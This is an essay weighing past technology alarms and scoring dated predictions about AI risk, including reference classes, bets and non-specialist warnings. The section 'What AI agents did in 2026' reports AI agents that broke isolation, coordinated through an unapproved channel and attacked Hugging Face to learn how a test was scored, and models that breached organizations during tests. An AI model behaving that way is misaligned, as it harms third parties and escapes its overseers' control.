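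The physicists who designed the atomic bomb privately raised an alarm about extinction. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it. Enrico Fermi still offered bets on whether the air would ignite before the first test in July 1945. The test did not set off such a reaction. A report that Teller wrote with two colleagues in 1946 also concluded that the air wouldn't burn, though it recommended further work.

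In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or from tumour viruses might escape and make people ill. Specialists disagreed about the size of the risk, and James Watson, who had signed the appeal, later regretted it. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. Researchers then tested the danger, for example by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found it much smaller than they had feared. The American authorities relaxed the rules from the end of the 1970s. The technique has caused no known epidemic, and bacteria modified with it now make insulin for people with diabetes. The alarm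 was false, but the pause delayed some experiments by only about seven months.

Paul Ehrlich, whose predictions of environmental collapse are in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, did much worse at predicting famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Some agricultural experts shared his fears, while others pointed to new varieties of wheat that were already raising harvests in India and Pakistan. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million people, and the world's population has more than doubled since he wrote. His defenders can't easily credit his warning with preventing the other deaths, because he had written that no emergency programme could prevent them. Palladium counts the episode as a technology alarm because modern farming and medicine had caused the population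 growth, though it could also be classed as an alarm about high birth rates.

### The estimate depends on the class

Four of the six alarms were false, and two had mixed or disputed results. If AI is comparable to these cases, the warnings about it look weak. That conclusion changes if we add the three alarms about asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone, or if we group the nine cases differently.

| Reference class | Cases | False | True | Mixed or disputed |
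|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six alarms above | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The six plus asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Those of the nine that specialists in the subject raised | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Those that specialists raised and still took seriously a decade later | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Those of the nine that threatened human extinction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines more capable than people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

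Depending on the row of the table, all the alarms were false, none were, or there is nothing to count. None of these shares is a usable estimate for AI, because the cases are few and hand-picked. The table illustrates the *reference class problem*. Every new danger belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no one can choose between them by statistics alone. A broad class includes many cases that have little in common with AI, while a narrow one has more similar cases but so few that chance can easily account for the result. For example, if 30 per cent of extinction alarms were true, two chosen at random would both be false about half the time.

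People can also choose which past alarms to compare AI with after deciding what answer they want. A sceptic will accurately describe AI as a new technology that frightens the public, and a worried researcher will just as accurately describe it as a danger that specialists continue to take seriously.

In three of the six cases, specialists could check the danger without risking the disaster itself. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like the collider's many times, Bethe could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and biologists could test their bacteria on mice. Superintelligence has no natural precedent, nobody has a calculation of its danger that most specialists accept, and researchers can test only weaker systems. Specialists therefore can't dismiss the alarm about AI on the same grounds, though this doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

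### A century of predicted apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes a better case for the sceptics than Guo did, and it contradicts her account of history. He finds no popular fear in the railway age that technology would destroy civilization. The closest was the "coal question", the worry that industry would one day run out of fuel, and it hardly affected anyone outside intellectual circles.

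According to Palladium, the mood changed with the First World War. Politicians and writers in the 1920s and 1930s widely expected the next war to destroy civilization, and in 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would do most of the damage. After 1945 people feared particular technologies, and each fear followed a similar course. Intellectuals argued, often correctly, that something could destroy civilization if it went far enough. Then some of them argued, on much weaker grounds, that it would do so within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists dropped the remaining qualifications. After 20 or 30 years without a catastrophe, most people lost interest. Palladium concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and that AI is the latest technology to meet that demand.

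This argument is a good reason to check how any warning about AI gets from "possible" to "soon", but it is a flawed record of false alarms. Palladium itself says that the older fears faded because people got tired of waiting, and rarely because anyone had refuted them. Warnings about nuclear war mostly described what would happen if there was one. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 shows that one was not certain, but it is little evidence of how many people such a war would kill.

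The interwar alarm is also hard to classify as right or wrong. Civilization survived the Second World War, and Palladium estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, a similar share to the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. But Baldwin had correctly foreseen the bombing of cities. Predictions that civilization would end were exaggerated, yet a government that dismissed them as a false alarm would have made a terrible mistake, because the war that came was the deadliest in history. Palladium also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, as the doses did in Alexander's story of the experimental drug.

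People who fear AI usually reply that earlier panics rarely predicted extinction and rarely had leading specialists behind them. This is true of the panic about trains and of most of the other cases. Berg and his colleagues were leading specialists, but they feared disease rather than extinction. Many of the programmers who warned about Y2K were also leading specialists, but few of them expected more than a serious disruption. Wagner predicted the end of the world, but hardly any physicists agreed with him. Ehrlich was a scientist writing outside his speciality, and he expected most of humanity to survive.

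The exception is the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, since some of the world's best physicists took that possibility of extinction seriously and the alarm was false. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception, because the people who knew most about the technique were wrong about its danger. Expert backing therefore doesn't guarantee that an alarm is correct. The reply is also weaker against Palladium than against Guo, because prominent scientists backed several of the fears that came after 1945. Szilard, whose chain reaction Russell cites as a warning to sceptics, popularized the idea of a cobalt bomb that could poison the whole planet with radiation, but nobody built one.

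But Teller's colleagues answered his question fairly quickly, and most of them accepted the answer. Hubinger and Hinton still give figures of about 10 per cent after years of argument, and nobody seems close to a comparable answer. Specialists' calculations also don't always turn out as well as Bethe's. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to add almost nothing took part in the reaction. The fallout injured people on inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

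A reader who wants a starting probability for AI must still choose a reference class, and that choice can outweigh much of the later evidence. Suppose one reader starts from Palladium's apocalypses and gives the danger a 1 per cent chance, while another starts from alarms that specialists continued to take seriously and gives it one in three. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The first should move to about 5 per cent and the second to about 71. The imaginary halt to AI research, which was worthwhile only above 20 per cent, would therefore be worthwhile by the second reader's estimate but not by the first's.

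## Have earlier warnings about AI come true?

Readers can learn from how earlier AI warnings turned out, whether they start at 1 per cent or one in three. The charge that earlier predictions failed can be tested only on *dated claims*, which name an event and a time limit.

Several famous warnings about AI gave no date by which the harm would happen. They include the pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023); OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which explained why the company was withholding its text generator GPT-2; and the one-sentence statement on extinction in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Others who issued warnings gave dates, including Hinton, Elon Musk, the World Economic Forum and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

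| Who and when | Warning | By when | Stated probability | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | AI causes "something seriously dangerous" | 2019, or 2024 at most | None | Failed, if it was a forecast |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | None, but "completely obvious" | Failed, except on some narrow tasks |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | None, but he took a bet | Pending |
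| OpenAI, 2019 | People misuse GPT-2 for fake news and spam | No date | None | Never a dated prediction |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI poses "profound risks" | No date | None | Never a prediction |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI could cause extinction | No date | None | Never a prediction |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | None at first, later 50% within 20 years | Pending |
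| Amodei, July 2023 | AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Substantial risk" | No known attack; capability disputed |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information, some of it made with AI, disrupts elections | Early 2026 | None | Mostly failed as regards AI |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence arrives | End of 2027 | None | Pending, behind schedule |
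| Many AI safety researchers | AI systems pursue a goal by means nobody authorized | No date | None | Borne out on a small scale |

Four of the deadlines have passed, and none of those four warnings clearly came true. The warnings on this list were chosen because they are famous, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all AI warnings that are false alarms.

Musk gave a timeframe for his warning but hardly specified the event. In a comment on the website Edge, he wrote that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most, and that this was "not a case of crying wolf". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed the words but said he had meant them for a private email. Fortune (2022) later paraphrased him as saying that humanity had 5 to 10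 years until something dangerous happened, which turns a statement about risk into a forecast. On that reading, he was wrong by the end of 2024. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum post that preserved a longer text of the comment, shows that he had in mind digital superintelligences "escaping into the Internet", and nobody had built one by then.

### Warnings with no deadline

GPT-2 was a model that predicted the next word of a text and often wrote coherent longer passages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. In February 2019 it released only a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right. Critics now remember this as OpenAI declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but The Gradient's *OpenAI* attributes that phrase to the media coverage. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized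 OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without backing them up, which would be a fair objection to anyone who gave a warning that way.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already out. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but readers found the largest version's text barely more credible than that of a version half its size (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10).

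GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm in the looser sense, because the harm OpenAI feared from this particular model mostly didn't appear. The false alarm also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the text generator, and some built their own in the meantime. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more coherent, and spammers and propagandists have used later ones.

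The signatories of the pause letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization. The Future of Life Institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI sooner than many people did. The companies went on to train far more powerful systems without a catastrophe. That outcome refutes any prediction that the next model would cause a catastrophe, but the letter contains no such prediction. When the six months were up, the institute called for regulation again and collected signatories' reflections in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

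Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all signed the extinction statement, which says only that the world should treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told MIT Technology Review (*How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*) that the drafters chose "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things. The drafters specified the event but gave no date or probability.

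### The radiologists

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is the clearest failure. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him allowing that "It might be 10 years".

Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent, and they are still in short supply. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) also reports a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

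The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise and was partly right. AI detects some conditions well, but Gans quotes a review that found most of these models look for a single condition in one type of image. A radiologist would therefore have to switch between dozens of them. The advice depended on hospitals, insurers and regulators, which Hinton knew much less about. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

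Hinton now calls his forecast about radiologists "way early" and gives two reasons for the mistake, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Cheaper interpretation led hospitals to do more scans instead of hiring fewer doctors. He had also based his idea of the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. In 2025 he had offered a weaker defence, that he had been speaking only about image analysis, which is difficult to reconcile with his earlier comparison of radiologists to a coyote that has already run off a cliff.

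This false alarm did some harm. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The episode is little evidence about extinction, but it does show a leading specialist confidently predicting what would happen outside his laboratory from what was happening inside it. He was much less sure of himself on *Newsnight* ten years later.

### Elections and biological weapons

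In January 2024, with billions of people about to vote, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that AI was making it easier to produce. The warning had some basis, because that month a fake recording of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary.

People did make deepfakes about the 2024 elections, as the warnings predicted, but the damage seems to have been far smaller than feared. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found that half of the cases involved no intention to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure,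 and nobody can count every vote that a fake recording changed. Still, there is little sign that AI decided a major election in 2024.

Amodei's warning about biology is harder to judge. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI would supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026 with no known attack of this kind. But he was describing what AI would make possible without safeguards, and companies did add them, so the absence of an attack doesn't directly test his warning.

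The best direct test is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

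These percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is still evidence against the idea that AI in mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist. But the trial used models available at the start of Amodei's window, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the stronger models of 2026. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

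### A public search for failed predictions

Around the time Roose described the crying-wolf problem at the DealBook Summit, a blogger who shares the fears behind the warnings looked for evidence of it. She examined several published accusations that AI safety advocates had cried wolf, and none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met her standard.

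She acknowledged that fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, that her followers leaned towards her own side, and that she had set a high bar. Nobody can show that such predictions don't exist without checking everything the people giving the warnings have written. Musk's comment, whose ten-year window had just ended, comes close to what she asked for. Her search therefore suggests only that failed predictions of AI catastrophe aren't common enough for critics to produce easily, though some may exist.

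People mostly sent the blogger complaints about proposed rules instead. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit group, had classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. The protest group StopAI was also accused of having once said that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction and should be deleted, but the blogger couldn't verify this. She answered that proposing regulation at some level of computing power isn't the same as predicting a catastrophe at that level, though she agreed that some of the limits were far too low.

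Her distinction is right in principle, but how much it excuses depends on what the proposed rule would require. By the cost-loss rule, anyone who proposes a precaution implies that the danger is likely enough to justify its cost. An outside audit is cheap, so a group could demand one at 10²³ operations even if it thought a catastrophe at that size extremely unlikely. One commenter recalled that most of the proposed limits triggered measures such as liability rules, not bans. A string of harmless models doesn't discredit proposals of that kind.

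Besides audits, The Future Society wanted developers to commit to pausing or even withdrawing models that they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". That is expensive, and it makes sense only if models of that size are fairly dangerous. Demanding that companies delete every such model implies an even greater danger. Strictly speaking, these groups didn't make a prediction that failed, but they did make a judgement about risk. The harmless use of models above the limit counts against that judgement, so critics can reasonably trust the next limit these groups propose somewhat less.

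The blogger also set a deadline for her own side. She thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't emerged within ten years at most, or by around the beginning of 2035.

### What AI agents did in 2026

For decades, people worried about AI have argued that a system pursuing almost any goal might get around restrictions or gain unauthorized access because doing so would help it reach the goal. They seldom said when this would happen, but in 2026 it began to happen outside the laboratory.

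In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

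In a similar case, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests.

These events match the general description in earlier warnings. The agents worked together, in a way nobody had authorized, to do what a test seemed to reward. They weren't hostile or trying to survive. People who had dismissed this as science fiction now have reason to take that part of the argument more seriously.

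Big Technology, an industry newsletter, calls the Hugging Face attack a glimpse of what researchers fear, but says that the risk of extinction remains "completely unquantifiable" and that figures such as 10 per cent are guesswork. The attack doesn't yield a percentage, but it can shift a reader's existing estimate. Suppose that an incident like this by 2026 was 60 per cent likely if advanced AI is on course to become catastrophic, and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. The attack would then double the odds that AI is on that course. An estimate of 1 per cent would rise to about 2 per cent, and an estimate of one in three would rise to one in two.

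Those likelihoods are invented, and nobody on either side recorded real ones before July. A ratio much above two would be hard to defend, because someone who sees AI as powerful but unreliable software would also have expected accidents. The agents had been assigned hacking tasks, the damage was limited, and people stopped them. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to keep control while people tried to take it back, and have some means of killing everyone. The incidents are evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems, but we can't infer from them whether a loss of control could be permanent.

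### Forecasts that are still running

Critics have accused Hinton of crying wolf about both radiologists and superhuman AI, but none of his deadlines for superhuman AI has passed. In 2023 he shortened his old estimate of 30 to 50 years, which Musto records, to between 5 and 20. He later put the chance that AI becomes smarter than people within 20 years at 50 per cent, according to Analytics India Magazine. In April 2025 he said 4 to 19 years, which PPC Land presented as a significant acceleration, but in calendar years the range moved back slightly, from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044. A one-year delay over two years does not suggest that he keeps postponing the same deadline, and in September 2026 he brought the date forward, to perhaps 10 years or less.

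Because Hinton's range spans 15 years, he could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone could prove it. He has also predicted that AI will surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Fortune, 2026), a narrower forecast that will be easier to check.

*AI 2027* is more useful for scoring because it describes month by month what its writers expected on the way to superintelligence. When they graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A later check put the figure nearer 75 per cent. The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, some 32 months later. At a steady 65 per cent of that pace, superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029, and at 75 per cent in late 2028.

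The writers graded their own forecast, and they had to use judgement to average many measures into one pace. Even so, the forecast, which many readers had thought absurd, was too fast by a quarter to a third, a respectable result for the first part of the scenario. It is much weaker evidence about the later part, in which AI begins to improve itself and may kill everyone, because the progress they graded came before that part.

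Some people who warn about AI have bet money on their beliefs. A pessimist couldn't collect after the world ended, so the optimist pays in advance. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes paying $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. That is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, which even someone who expected to survive might have accepted. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end was.

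*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a similar bet between Greg Colbourn and Caplan, but Colbourn has made a more revealing one with another man. In 2024 the man gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay him back double, again adjusted for inflation. That is equivalent to interest of more than 20 per cent a year. If Colbourn could otherwise borrow at 5 per cent above inflation, the deal would be worth taking only if he thought the chance of everyone dying before 2028 was at least about 40 per cent, or if he valued the donation for its own sake.

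### How have the sceptics done?

The same rules apply to people who said that AI would *not* do something.

| Who and when | Claim | By when | Backed by | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2017 | AI will not end the world | 1 January 2030 | A bet | Pending, right so far |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | AI will reach at most one of several milestones | 1 January 2026 | An even-odds bet | Failed |
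| Marcus, 2022 | AI will not pass three of five tests | End of 2029 | The offer of a bet | Pending |
| Caplan, 2023 | No AI will get As on five of his six latest exams | 30 January 2029 | A bet | Pending, but he will probably lose |
| Caplan, against Holden Karnofsky | AI will not transform the world economy | End of 2044 | A bet | Pending |

After ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would be getting As on Caplan's exams by 2029. Caplan argued that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. About three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, with what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan admits to "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the answers had got into GPT-4's training data, so he tried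 a new exam, and he reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the top score.

Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row before this. His record was excellent, but it was on other subjects. He also based his 95 per cent on a reference class of disappointing products, which was a poor guide to whether a particular program would soon pass a particular test.

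Barnett had made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet to people who expected rapid AI progress. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the bet's milestones, which included scoring above 90 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. One of the two, apparently Barnett, conceded in a comment there that "my AI timelines were simply too long". He hadn't noticed that he would lose if past trends merely continued.

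Marcus's five tests include explaining what is happening in a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so an AI would need much more than good exam marks to pass them. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky is also about AI's effects on the world. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan expects AI to take decades to work its "ultimate magic", as electricity did.

Sceptics have erred mainly by underestimating what AI could do in tests, while people warning about AI have erred mainly by expecting it to change the wider world too soon, as with radiologists and elections. Someone who predicted rapid progress on tests and slow effects elsewhere would have been more accurate than either group. On extinction, sceptics who say AI will stay too weak to be dangerous have a poor record, but people who expect a capable system to transform the world almost at once need to explain why the change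 would be faster than it has been so far. There are few cases to judge from, and in 2026 some of the effects outside the laboratory did arrive quickly.

Many of the most confident reassurances about AI can't be scored. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he was keeping an open mind, though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fears "preposterously ridiculous". Neither man gave a date or a probability, so their reassurances, like the pause letter, were not predictions. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, came closest to making a testable claim when she said in 2023 that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than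 there had been in 1950. Whether or not she was right then, it would be hard to make the same claim after July 2026.

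## How much should a warning from a famous non-specialist count?

Most famous people who have warned about AI have made few claims tied to a date, so a reader can't judge them by their track record. Many are *non-specialists*, people speaking outside the fields in which they have trained or published, even if they are eminent elsewhere. How much their warnings should count depends largely on what they claimed to know and who told them.

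### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. It draws on physics for one claim, that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. The article credits the rest of the argument to others. Irving Good suggested in 1965 that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and Vernor Vinge called the result a "singularity". Of Hawking's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were also physicists, and Stuart Russell had co-written a leading AI textbook.

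That December, a journalist asked Hawking about the software he used to speak. He replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He was more careful when he answered questions on Reddit in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* records him saying that AI researchers disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to be sure.

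The BBC also quoted Elon Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat". A few months earlier, he had recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. He also claimed private knowledge in his comment on Edge, writing that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, an AI company he had invested in, had no idea how fast the field was moving. So he had Bostrom's philosophical argument and his own impression of progress as an investor. He has since founded AI companies, which raises a separate question about his motives.

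Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined them in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of a threat superintelligence would be. He answered that he was concerned and agreed with Musk. A year later he said he agreed with Musk and Hawking (Hutt, *Bill Gates on Reddit*, 2016). Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mockingly welcomed him to the year's AI panic. MIT Technology Review later pointed out that Hawking and Musk weren't AI experts. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether they had passed on an expert's argument accurately.

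### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed the call. The signatories included AI specialists such as Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, first.

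The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives some of the signatories' reasons.

| Signatory | Claim | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Fry, actor | People could neither understand nor control superintelligence | "By definition" |
| Prince Harry | AI should serve humanity, and wisdom matters more than speed | None, but this is a value judgement |
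| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Pursuing superintelligence threatens the foundations of our common humanity | None |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Most people don't want AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells adverts | His impression of the public and the companies |
| Mark Beall, former Pentagon official | Prudence requires people to listen | Researchers' warnings, and technology leaders' bunkers |

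Beall is the most open about relying on others. Even Russell, who could have given his own estimate, cites the developers' belief that the technology has a significant chance of causing extinction. Fry's claim is the weakest as it stands, because AI that surpasses people isn't by definition uncontrollable. The statement Fry signed allows that scientists may one day agree they can control it.

### When can experts judge questions outside their field?

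In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne says that people trespass when they are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they aren't. In his account, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, while a trespasser lacks one or both. Ballantyne objects to trespassers' confident opinions, but not to their merely investigating.

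Trespassing is hard to avoid on what he calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the dinosaurs' extinction, for example, takes geology and climate science as well as the study of fossils. Whether AI could kill everyone is also a hybridized question, because it depends on biology, security and politics as well as computer science. An AI researcher who confidently predicts human extinction may therefore be trespassing too, as Hinton was when he gave hospitals advice about radiologists.

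Experts who realize that they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne examines three possible defences and thinks that each seldom works:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* He accepts this about astrology, but outsiders are usually bad at telling whether a field is worthless.
- *The expert's own field settles the question.* If anyone really had conclusive evidence, the experts would probably have stopped arguing.
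- *The expert's skills carry over.* This happens mainly between similar tasks, and the expert would still need the other field's evidence.

In one experiment on how skills carry over to new situations, boys in Cincinnati fired air guns at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But in Brazil, children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street failed at similar problems on paper in school. People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

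Ballantyne thinks trespassers can act responsibly by learning the other field, saying only what would follow if its experts were right, or testing their ideas on a colleague from that field. Hawking wrote the 2014 article with such a colleague, Russell, and most of its claims are about what could happen. He went further when he told the BBC that humans "would be superseded".

A famous non-specialist can direct readers to a specialist colleague's view, but this is less useful if the colleague isn't typical of the field, and an outsider may be unable to tell. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* describes Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, one of four institutes they had praised in their article for taking the problem seriously. Readers could learn from their article that a leading AI researcher was worried, but not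 how many of his colleagues agreed.

Other writers are more tolerant of trespassers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, though they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. That is a fair question about AI, since no profession has shown that it can predict what superintelligence would do. But the blog summarizes Ballantyne as saying that people should stay in their lane, and omits the ways he offers for them to work outside their own field.

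### Linus Pauling was right and wrong

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. In the 1950s he warned that radioactive fallout from weapons tests would cause cancers and birth defects. Scientists still argue about his numbers, but the danger was real. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

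Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did neither. He accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, and vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign. Ballantyne uses him as a leading example of a trespasser.

Pauling was right about fallout and wrong about vitamin C, so neither trusting him as a great scientist nor ignoring him as only a chemist would have worked both times. One man's record can't show how often famous outsiders are right, but in his case, whether the specialists' findings supported him was a better guide than his fame. He was applying what geneticists such as Hermann Muller had discovered about radiation and mutations when he warned about fallout, but his claims about vitamin C contradicted the people who had run the trials.

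### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when he can't rely on any opinion of his own about the subject. The novice can start with their arguments. Many of their statements will be *esoteric*, meaning that he can't check them, but he may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply. This is a useful sign of expertise, though a practised debater can fake it and a novice may not recognize a bad rebuttal.

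The novice can also find out how many other experts agree with each side, what credentials the two experts have, how their colleagues rate their competence, and whether either has a reason to be biased. Goldman thinks past record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now can become easy for a novice to check later. For example, few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

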